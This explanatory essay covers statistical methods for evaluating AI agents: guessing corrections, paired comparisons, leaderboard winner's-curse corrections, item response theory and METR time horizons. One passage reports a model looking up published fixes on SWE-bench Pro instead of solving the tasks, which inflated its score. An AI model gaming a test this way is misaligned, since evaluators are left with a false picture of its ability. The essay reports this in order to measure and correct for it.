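On a multiple-choice test, an agent that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Suppose it knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance g of being right. Its expected score is K + (1 − K)g, so the evaluator can work backwards:

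K = (score − g) ÷ (1 − g)

With four options, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. In Wiedmann and colleagues' astronomy test, the same correction lowers the specialist model's score from 67% to 56% and the language model's from 97% to 96%.

This correction removes the average benefit of guessing but not the luck. Dividing by 1 − g enlarges the errors along with the scores. Wang's two models, with 50 and 52 right out of 100 true-or-false questions, have corrected scores of 0% and 4%, each with a standard error of 10 points. The correction also assumes that agents either know an answer or guess blindly. An agent that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so its corrected score will overstate how many answers it knows.

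When every agent answers every question, the correction for guessing doesn't change their ranking. It is most useful for setting a minimum score. Wiedmann and colleagues counted an astronomy run as a serious attempt only if it scored more than 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Open-ended tasks such as software repair rarely need a correction, since a random edit almost never fixes a bug.

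### Giving both agents the same luck

Often an evaluator only wants to know which of two agents is better. If A takes one test and B takes another, B may simply have had the easier questions. If both take the same test, an easy draw benefits both and largely cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the two agents tend to find the same tasks hard, as language models usually do. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose the two agents have exactly the same chance of success on each task. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then:

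| | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 100 tasks | 7.1 points | 4.6 points |
| The same 100 tasks | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |

Pairing removes the luck in which tasks are drawn, and averaging repeated runs reduces the luck within each task, so the two work much better together. Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Without pairing or averaging, two models typically have to be 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

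Evaluators can sometimes give each agent the same random events in the environment as well. Programs generate these events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same events. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) used fixed seeds for 50 games of poker, then replayed the games with the same seeds and the players' positions switched, so each side got the same cards from the same seats.

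Fixing the seed for a model's own choices is much less useful than fixing the seed for the environment, because two models will turn the same random numbers into different words, which leaves no shared luck to cancel. Fixing the environment's seed also helps less once the agents have taken different actions and ended up in different situations.

### Bridge and poker

Duplicate bridge reduces the effect of luck by having several tables play the same deals. The organisers compare each pair with the other pairs who held the same cards, so a pair with terrible cards can win by losing less than the others did.

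Duplicate poker works similarly. In *Game Arena* (2026), ten language models played one another in pairs, and each pair played every deal twice with the hands swapped. If a model wins 40 chips with a pair of aces and its opponent then wins 60 with the same aces, the model has lost 20 chips overall. Even with the swaps, each match-up took 20,000 hands, or 900,000 for the whole tournament.

People can't play that many hands. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than 9 big blinds (a compulsory bet) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. But the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016).

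Their alternative is to estimate how much luck a player had and subtract it. The simplest version is

corrected result = result − (value of the cards dealt − average value of all possible cards)

If a player wins 50 chips with cards that are usually worth 30, and the average over all deals is zero, the corrected result is 20. The corrected result is also 20 for a player who loses 5 chips with cards that usually lose 25. The correction averages zero over all possible deals, so it favours nobody in the long run, even if the evaluator's estimates of the cards' value are poor. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, however.

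Statisticians call this technique a control variate. If the correlation between the results and the estimated luck is r, scaling the correction optimally multiplies the variance by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so about a fifth as many hands give the same precision.

AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, such as a program that bluffs one time in five, and averages over the other cards that this player could have held. In two-player no-limit poker, it cut the standard deviation by about 68%, enough to reach the same conclusion with a tenth of the hands. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses a newer version of AIVAT to test language models, and estimates that 5,000 hands gave the precision of about 150,000 uncorrected ones.

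A correction of this kind can reverse the apparent result. Pluribus, a program that played against five professionals at a time, finished its best-known experiment with fewer chips than it started with. But the corrected results showed that it was better than the humans, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*.

Kim and Sandholm demonstrate how someone could abuse the formula. They took 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment and chose the card values after seeing the results, to minimize the variance. All 14 players then appeared to be winning, at about 20 times the rate that poker players consider immense, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other choices, they could "prove" that any given player had won or had lost. An evaluator therefore has to fix the card values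 before looking at the data.

The method also requires known probabilities, such as the chance of being dealt an ace. Evaluators don't know the chance that a website will go down during a test. Outside games, the method could still correct for luck in which tasks are drawn. If some reference agents average 50% on a large pool of tasks and 54% on the 100 that an evaluator drew from it, those 100 were probably easier than average, and the evaluator can subtract up to 4 points from a new agent's score.

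### Why the leader is probably overrated

An agent's score is as likely to be too high as too low, unless someone selects agents by their scores, as a leaderboard does. The agent at the top is probably good, but it is also more likely than the others to have been lucky. Picking the best of several harnesses inflates a score in the same way.

Suppose ten equally good agents take the 100-task test from the earlier example, with one run per task and the same chance of success on each task. The winner's score will be about 6 points too high on average. With ten runs per task, the excess falls to about 2 points.

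Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this excess for real leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries again on each draw. They measured how much better the winner of each draw did on that draw than on the full benchmark, then scaled the result down because a test with more tasks is less noisy. The correction lowered the score of the two entries tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%.

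A difference of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in this leaderboard's top score in 2025. The order at the top is also very uncertain. The tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group, whose order can't be determined from the benchmark. A more cautious standard raises that number to 24.

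The problem is worse on small benchmarks. On a 50-task test of following instructions, the leader's correction was 3.9 points, and 19 of 81 models belonged to the leading group. Halving the excess requires about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it. However, the correction can't account for results that developers never publish. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 23.9% over ten runs, but its best run reached 26.4%. A developer who submitted only that run would raise the agent's score by 2.5 points, and nobody could detect this from the leaderboard.

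If all the entries took the same test and a buyer knows nothing else about them, the one with the highest score is still the best bet. The buyer should expect it to do somewhat worse than it did on the test, and can reasonably choose by price within the leading group.

### Luck that repetition can't remove

More runs bring an estimate closer to the agent's average result on the test, but they don't correct for flaws in the test itself. Suppose an agent can solve half of all new tasks of some kind but saw the answers to 20 of the 100 test tasks during training. It will score about 60% (20 memorised tasks and half of the other 80) however often the evaluator repeats the test. The evaluator would find the true rate of 50% only by testing the agent on new tasks.

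Agents can also find answers during the test. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the code's later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Pairing would not have helped, because the two models benefited by different amounts. The gap between them was 12.4 points with the answers available and 19.0 without.

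Faulty tasks have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If a task's checks reject correct repairs, a competent agent will fail it every time, and these consistent failures will look like a lack of skill. Someone has to read the tasks and the agents' work to find such errors.

### Achievements that happen once

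Some of the most impressive results come from a single trial. Wang notes that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would complain that the sample size was one. This is reasonable because an agent without the relevant ability would almost never solve one by luck.

But one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. An agent with a 5% chance of success would still succeed on its only attempt one time in 20, so one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any rate from 5% to 100%. Unreported failures widen the range further. An agent with a 0.2% chance at each of 1,000 open problems has an 86% chance of solving at least one, and someone who hears only about that success could easily overestimate the agent's ability. The developer should therefore report how many problems the agent tried and how many attempts it made at each.

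A solution gives an evaluator more information than the fact that the agent succeeded. Wang compares this with job interviews, where an interviewer learns a lot from a few hard questions by following the candidate's reasoning and watching for memorised answers. Evaluators can't repeat the test on a human mathematician who remembers the proof, but they can often check whether an AI system's success was luck by running the same model on the same problem again, with no memory of having solved it and no access to the published solution.

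## Difficulty estimated from which agents succeed

When two agents take different tests, the one with the lower success rate may have had harder tasks. Standardisation can correct for this, but only if every agent has results in every category of task. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, only requires the agents' tests to overlap. It estimates how hard each task is from which agents solve it, and how able each agent is from which tasks it solves.

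### The Rasch model

The simplest of these models is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and predicts

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is 1 unit higher than the difficulty, and to 95% if it is 3 units higher. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7, whatever the task.

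Suppose agents X and Y make 100 attempts at each of two tasks, but only task 2 is the same for both:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 20% | not tried | 35% |
| Y | not tried | 50% | 20% | 35% |

X and Y have equal averages, but Y is more able. On task 2, X's odds of success are 1 to 4 and Y's are 1 to 1. Y's odds are four times as high, so its ability is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. X's odds are also four times as high on task 1 as on task 2, so task 2 is 1.39 harder than task 1. Y's results show that task 3 is 1.39 harder than task 2. If X's ability is 0, Y's is 1.39 and the three difficulties are 0, 1.39 and 2.77.

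These numbers also predict the missing results. Y should solve task 1 on 80% of attempts, and X should solve task 3 on 6%. If Y solved task 1 on only 30% of attempts, the model would be wrong, because Y would be better than X at one task and worse at another.

Real results rarely fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. It might start with every ability and difficulty at zero, which predicts a 50% success rate for every agent on every task. Both agents succeeded only 35% of the time, so it would lower their abilities by the same amount, and it would make task 3 harder than task 1. Y's tasks were harder than X's, so it would next raise Y's ability relative to X's. It continues until the predicted total successes for each agent and for each task match the actual totals.

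### What the results cannot determine

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the model to 497 agents and 5,230 tasks and set the average ability to zero. With that choice, adding a few weak agents would raise the estimated abilities of all the others, even though none had improved. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it also makes no sense to call an agent with an ability of 2 twice as able as one with an ability of 1.

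The results must also connect all the agents and tasks. If X had tried only task 1 and Y only task 3, an evaluator could raise the estimates of Y's ability and task 3's difficulty by the same amount and still match the results. For the same reason, two benchmarks with no agents in common can't share a scale without further assumptions.

A task that every agent always fails has no definite difficulty either. Suppose 11 agents with an ability of 0 each fail a task four times. If the task's difficulty is 3, there is a 12% chance of seeing all 44 failures. At a difficulty of 5 the chance is 74%, and at 10 it is 99.8%. The fit keeps improving as the difficulty rises, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. Most software avoids this by adding a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before any results come in. This makes the estimate finite, but its value depends on the prior,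 because the data show only that the task is very hard for these agents. The same problem arises for a task that every agent always solves, whose estimated difficulty is infinitely low, and for an agent that never fails, whose estimated ability is infinitely high.

### Discrimination, guessing and Elo ratings

The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. A common extension gives each task a slope α, called its discrimination:

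P(success) = σ(α(θ − β))

If two agents have abilities of 0 and 1 and a task has a difficulty of 0.5, their chances of success are 27% and 73% when the task's slope is 2. When the slope is 0.5, their chances are 44% and 56%, so a success is much weaker evidence of ability. Slopes also make the unit of the scale arbitrary. Doubling every slope and halving every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose a unit as well as a zero point.

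Another extension adds the chance g of guessing correctly:

P(success) = g + (1 − g) · σ(α(θ − β))

This is the earlier formula for guessing, with the model's prediction in place of the share of answers the agent knows. Without g, hard multiple-choice questions would seem easier than they are.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same idea with an opponent in place of the task. If the opponent's rating is higher by d points,

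expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

This is the Rasch formula in different units. One unit of Rasch ability equals about 174 Elo points, so Y's lead over X would be 241 points. After each game, a player's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected score, much like a single step in fitting a Rasch model. Some language-model leaderboards, such as LMArena, calculate similar ratings from people's votes between two models' answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that such ratings require many human votes and don't measure how hard any benchmark is.

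### Eleven agents repairing insecure software

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) applied the Rasch model to a software security test. They made 250 tasks by planting vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. The agent is told what kinds of attack the program might face, but not what is wrong with it or where. Its repair passes only if it blocks the attacks and keeps the program working. Eleven agents made four attempts at each task, for 11,000 attempts.

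The agents fell into three tiers. The table compares each tier's average success rate with the model's prediction for the task of median difficulty:

| Tier | Agents | Average over all tasks | Predicted on the median task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 77% |
| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 56% | 61% |
| Lower | GLM 5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Hy4 Preview, Qwen 3.8 Max | 45% | 42% |

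The top tier's success rate is 35 points above the lower tier's on the median task but only about 20 points above it on average, because the full set includes many tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate them. In the model, the gap in ability is about 1.5 units on every task, so the top tier should solve 34% of attempts at a task where the lower tier solves 10%, and 98% where the lower tier solves 90%.

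The Rasch model ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates, as it always does when every agent makes the same number of attempts at every task. The model also places each task on the same scale as the agents. It puts 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent should solve each of them less than half the time. The margin of error is wide, from 48 to 78 tasks. Of the 250 tasks, 20 were never solved, so nobody can tell from these results how much better an agent would have to be to solve them.

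The fit also can't show that GPT-6 Astra is more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, because it describes each agent by a single ability, and theirs are nearly equal. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes passed and sometimes failed on 66 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so on only 44. The Rasch model predicts nearly equal numbers for two such agents, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large.

Each ability estimate here describes a model together with its harness. Claude Opus 5.5 ran only in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra only in Codex, so the results can't show how much either harness contributed. Eight of the other models all ran in OpenCode, so comparisons among them better reflect differences between the models themselves.

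### Separate abilities for the model and the harness

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into two parts:

P(success) = σ(θ(model) + θ(harness) − β)

They wanted to put the public results of four programming benchmarks on a common scale, which requires overlap between the leaderboards. Few complete agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and harnesses do, so these provide the overlap.

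In the combined fit, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33 and the Claude Code harness −0.71, for a total of 2.62. Among tasks that at least one agent solved, the average difficulty is 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO, a test of making programs run faster. For tasks of average difficulty, these values give Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code a predicted success rate of 90% on SWE-bench Pro and 43% on GSO. With the Terminus KIRA harness, whose ability is 0.73, the GSO figure would be 76%.

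Ge and colleagues tested the approach by hiding some results and predicting them from the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For tasks with no results, they estimated difficulty from material such as the problem statement, the code and the reference solution. The upper limit in the table comes from a model that had already seen the hidden results.

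| What they hid | Simple baseline | Prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairings of known models and harnesses | 0.84–0.85 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |
| New tasks from a known benchmark | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| An entire benchmark | 0.57–0.64 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.91 |

They also hid individual results at random. On SWE-bench Pro, the split model was almost as accurate as an ordinary Rasch model with a separate ability for every agent, scoring 0.870 against 0.875.

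Predicting a new pairing's ability can reduce the number of tasks needed to test it. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 0.79 units on average before the pairing had attempted any tasks. An evaluator who knew nothing about the pairing and chose tasks at random needed about 10 tasks to reach the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues then picked each next task to be as informative as possible, meaning one the agent had close to a 50% chance of solving. After about 40 tasks, starting with a prediction no longer gave an advantage.

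The high AUC figures are weaker evidence for adding the two abilities than they appear. A prediction's AUC rises if it gets either the agents or the tasks roughly right. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task the same difficulty produces an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produces 0.806. In the test of new pairings, a baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task scored about 0.85. Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the abilities on SWE-bench Verified. Adding them scored 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller of the two each scored 0.937. These scores are too close to establish that addition is correct.

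### When adding the abilities fails

If the abilities of model and harness add, the gap in ability between two models is the same in every harness. The gap in their success rates can still vary, because a harness that adds 1 unit of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73% but a 95% chance only to 98%. Unequal gains in percentage points are therefore no evidence against the additive formula, but a reversal in the models' ranking is. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra swapped places when the harness changed. No choice of abilities in the formula predicts that, though luck could account for a small reversal.

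One formula that Ge and colleagues tried does allow reversals. It multiplies the harness's ability by a number for how sensitive each model is to its harness. Its AUC was also 0.939, no better than that of simple addition. Reversals may have been rare in that data, or AUC may be too coarse to detect them.

The data were also a weak test of the additive formula. Of the 72 harnesses in the combined fit, 46 appeared only once. The fit can set such a harness's ability to whatever value matches its one agent's results, so those results can't show that the formula is wrong. Even on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had more variety, the average model ran in only three harnesses. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may stop holding as developers train more models alongside their own harnesses. A prediction for a new pairing of model and harness is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a developer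 should test the pairing before relying on it, especially if the model was built for a different harness.

### Treating a whole benchmark as one task

Many developers publish only a model's overall score on a benchmark, not its result on each task. Ho and colleagues therefore treat each benchmark as if it were one large task:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) · (C(m) − D(b)))

Here C(m) is the capability of model m, D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α(b) is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope, because models improve on it gradually. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the formula can still place old and new models on one scale if a chain of overlapping benchmarks connects them.

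The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where benchmarks are most informative. It estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale's zero point and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two values have no margin of error.

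A 10-point gain in a model's index raises its expected score more on some benchmarks than on others. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports index values of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5. These values correspond to expected scores of 75% and 78% on WeirdML, and 95% and 96% on ARC-AGI.

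Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The results alone can't establish this, because it depends on the choice of σ as the curve. In the Rasch example, X and Y had abilities of 0 and 1.39. Replacing every ability and difficulty with its exponential gives X and Y abilities of 1 and 4. The formula ability ÷ (ability + difficulty) then makes exactly the same predictions, but steps that were equal on the original scale are unequal on the new one. Whether AI progress appears to have sped up can therefore depend partly on the choice of scale.

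Working with whole benchmarks has its own drawbacks. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice, even though the questions would be the same. Developers may publish only their models' best results, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it. A model's index can shift slightly when other models and benchmarks are added, even if its own scores stay the same. Models with a narrow speciality may get a low index even if they are excellent at it.

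### Difficulty relative to the agents tested

A common objection is that a fitted difficulty describes the agents as much as the task. Krsteski and Meyer acknowledge that the estimate can reflect how familiar a task is, how strict its checks are and whether it is possible at all. In CWE-bench, an attempt blocked by a developer's safety filter counts as a failure, so some tasks may look hard only because they trigger the filters.

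The order of difficulty might even change with a different group of agents. Most people find it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but the multiplication was easier for the computers of the 1980s.

If the Rasch model fits, the gap between two tasks' difficulties doesn't depend on how able the agents are. X solves tasks 1 and 2 at rates of 50% and 20%, which puts the tasks 1.39 apart in log-odds. The predicted rates for Y, 80% and 50%, give the same gap. An evaluator can check this by estimating the difficulties separately from two groups of agents, such as older and newer models. If the two sets of estimates differ only by a constant, the scale works for both groups. This is a good answer to the worry that the agents were too weak or too strong, but it doesn't extend to very different kinds of agents, so agreement among language models is little evidence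 about what people would find hard.

Krsteski and Meyer also predict each task's difficulty from its description and other information available before any agent attempts it, then look for large errors. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a faulty check, and one that turns out much easier may be familiar from training. The predictions are rough, so a large error is a reason to inspect a task but not to discard it. Within benchmarks, the correlation between the predicted and fitted rankings was 0.40 when other tasks from the same benchmark were available, and 0.23 for a new benchmark.

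### Ability and average accuracy

Jo and Wilson object that evaluators often treat ability and accuracy as the same thing. An average score counts every question equally. Item response theory is instead used to estimate a hidden quantity that would explain the whole pattern of answers, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same results.

A test might have two tasks, both with a difficulty of 0, but one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.5. An agent that solves only the first task and an agent that solves only the second both have an accuracy of 50%, but their best-fitting abilities are 0.86 and −0.86, respectively. The first agent ranks higher because the task it solved separates strong agents from weak ones more sharply.

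Giving the second task less weight is sensible if its results are mostly noise. But a task can also have a low slope because it requires a useful skill that the rest of the test doesn't, and then the model discounts a skill that a customer may need. An employer who wants both tasks done equally often should use the average. A researcher who wants to predict results on further tasks like these has more reason to use the fitted ability.

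Jo and Wilson compared the approaches on seven small open models and eight kinds of question, using several phrasings of each question. The rankings mostly agreed. Item response theory separated some models that had similar averages, and needed fewer questions to do it. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two kinds of question but a higher estimated ability on one of them, which Jo and Wilson attribute to the harder questions in that set.

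They also doubt an assumption behind both approaches, that an agent's errors are random once its ability is taken into account. Rewording a question or changing the instructions can shift a language model's results in one direction, and testing the model on more questions in the same style will not average out this shift. They propose varying the wording and estimating its effect.

Jo and Wilson accept that developers may use a quick number to guide their work without a theory of ability, but argue that a plain average also rests on assumptions, including that every question is equally informative. They agree that it matters whether a score predicts results in real use, and think a clear definition of ability helps explain what the score predicts. They recommend that evaluators say what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where possible, check whether their conclusions hold under another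 definition. This check matters most when agents have attempted different tasks or when tasks have different slopes, because ability and accuracy can then rank agents differently.

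## Difficulty measured without comparing agents

A task's difficulty can be measured before any agent attempts it. The candidate measures are the time a skilled person needs, the complexity of the simplest solution that is good enough, and the chance that a random choice would do as well. Item response theory, by contrast, can't place a task on its scale until some agents have solved it and others have failed.

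### How METR fits a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An AI agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The calculation has four steps:

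1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between about a second and 30 hours.
2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without usable times, METR relies on an estimate.
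3. The agent makes several attempts at each task, usually six to eight.
4. A computer finds the curve that makes those successes and failures most probable.

METR uses the curve

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is a slope. This is the Rasch formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that each agent has its own slope. When β is 1, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t). An agent with a horizon of two hours then has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one. In general, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

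METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that ten versions of one problem don't count ten times. It then refits the curve to many random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts, which gives a 95% interval for h.

The contractors are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less. Tasks of similar length also vary a lot in difficulty. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

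### The estimates and their uncertainty

In January 2026, METR published these estimates from the 228-task suite:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 min to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

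In March METR corrected a mistake in its model fitting, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for 5 of those.

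The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the individual figures. When METR replaced its earlier suite of 170 tasks, its estimate of the time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% for the first GPT-4. As a result, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The trend is still more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But if only the times for the longest tasks were too long, growth would look too fast, and people have rarely timed those tasks.

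METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates how much a horizon near the limit of the suite depends on the method:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |
| Correcting for errors in the human times (a rough estimate) | 7 h 38 min |

The second row is odd because the model has a shorter horizon despite being credited with better results. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus sometimes failed them. The standard fit accounts for those failures by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon is shorter, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

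The last row reflects how much human times vary. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, for the same reason that the leader on a leaderboard is probably overrated. METR is very uncertain how large a correction this requires. It also found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally give results within its published intervals, and it regards the selection of tasks as the larger source of uncertainty.

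### Time horizons in other kinds of work

A horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In some domains, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it.

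OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents doing real work inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon for this work was therefore probably between two and three hours, much shorter than the 12 hours METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

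Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. This is a sound objection to reading the chart as a forecast for whole jobs, but it isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR has said for some time that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The two sets of human times may also differ, because if OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who already know the project, METR's contractors would take longer to do the same work.

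*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

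### Tasks that take longer but are no harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They used an item response model in which

difficulty of a task = f(log₂ of its human time) + effect of its task family + the task's own deviation

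The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's formula makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian allow it to curve as long as it never decreases.

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For these models, a typical half-hour task was barely harder than a typical two-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

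To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian hid whole families of tasks and predicted their outcomes. The bent curve did better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4-era models. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding changes our view of how AI reached its present level more than our view of how capable it is now.

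The same analysis also estimates each model's ability, as any item response model does. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with only approximate labels in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that f could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite had no tasks.

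### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

A time-horizon curve shows how an agent's success rate varies with task length, not necessarily what happens during a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. An agent with a 50% chance at a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance at a two-hour task. Ord and others later found that success fell more slowly than this on long tasks, and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

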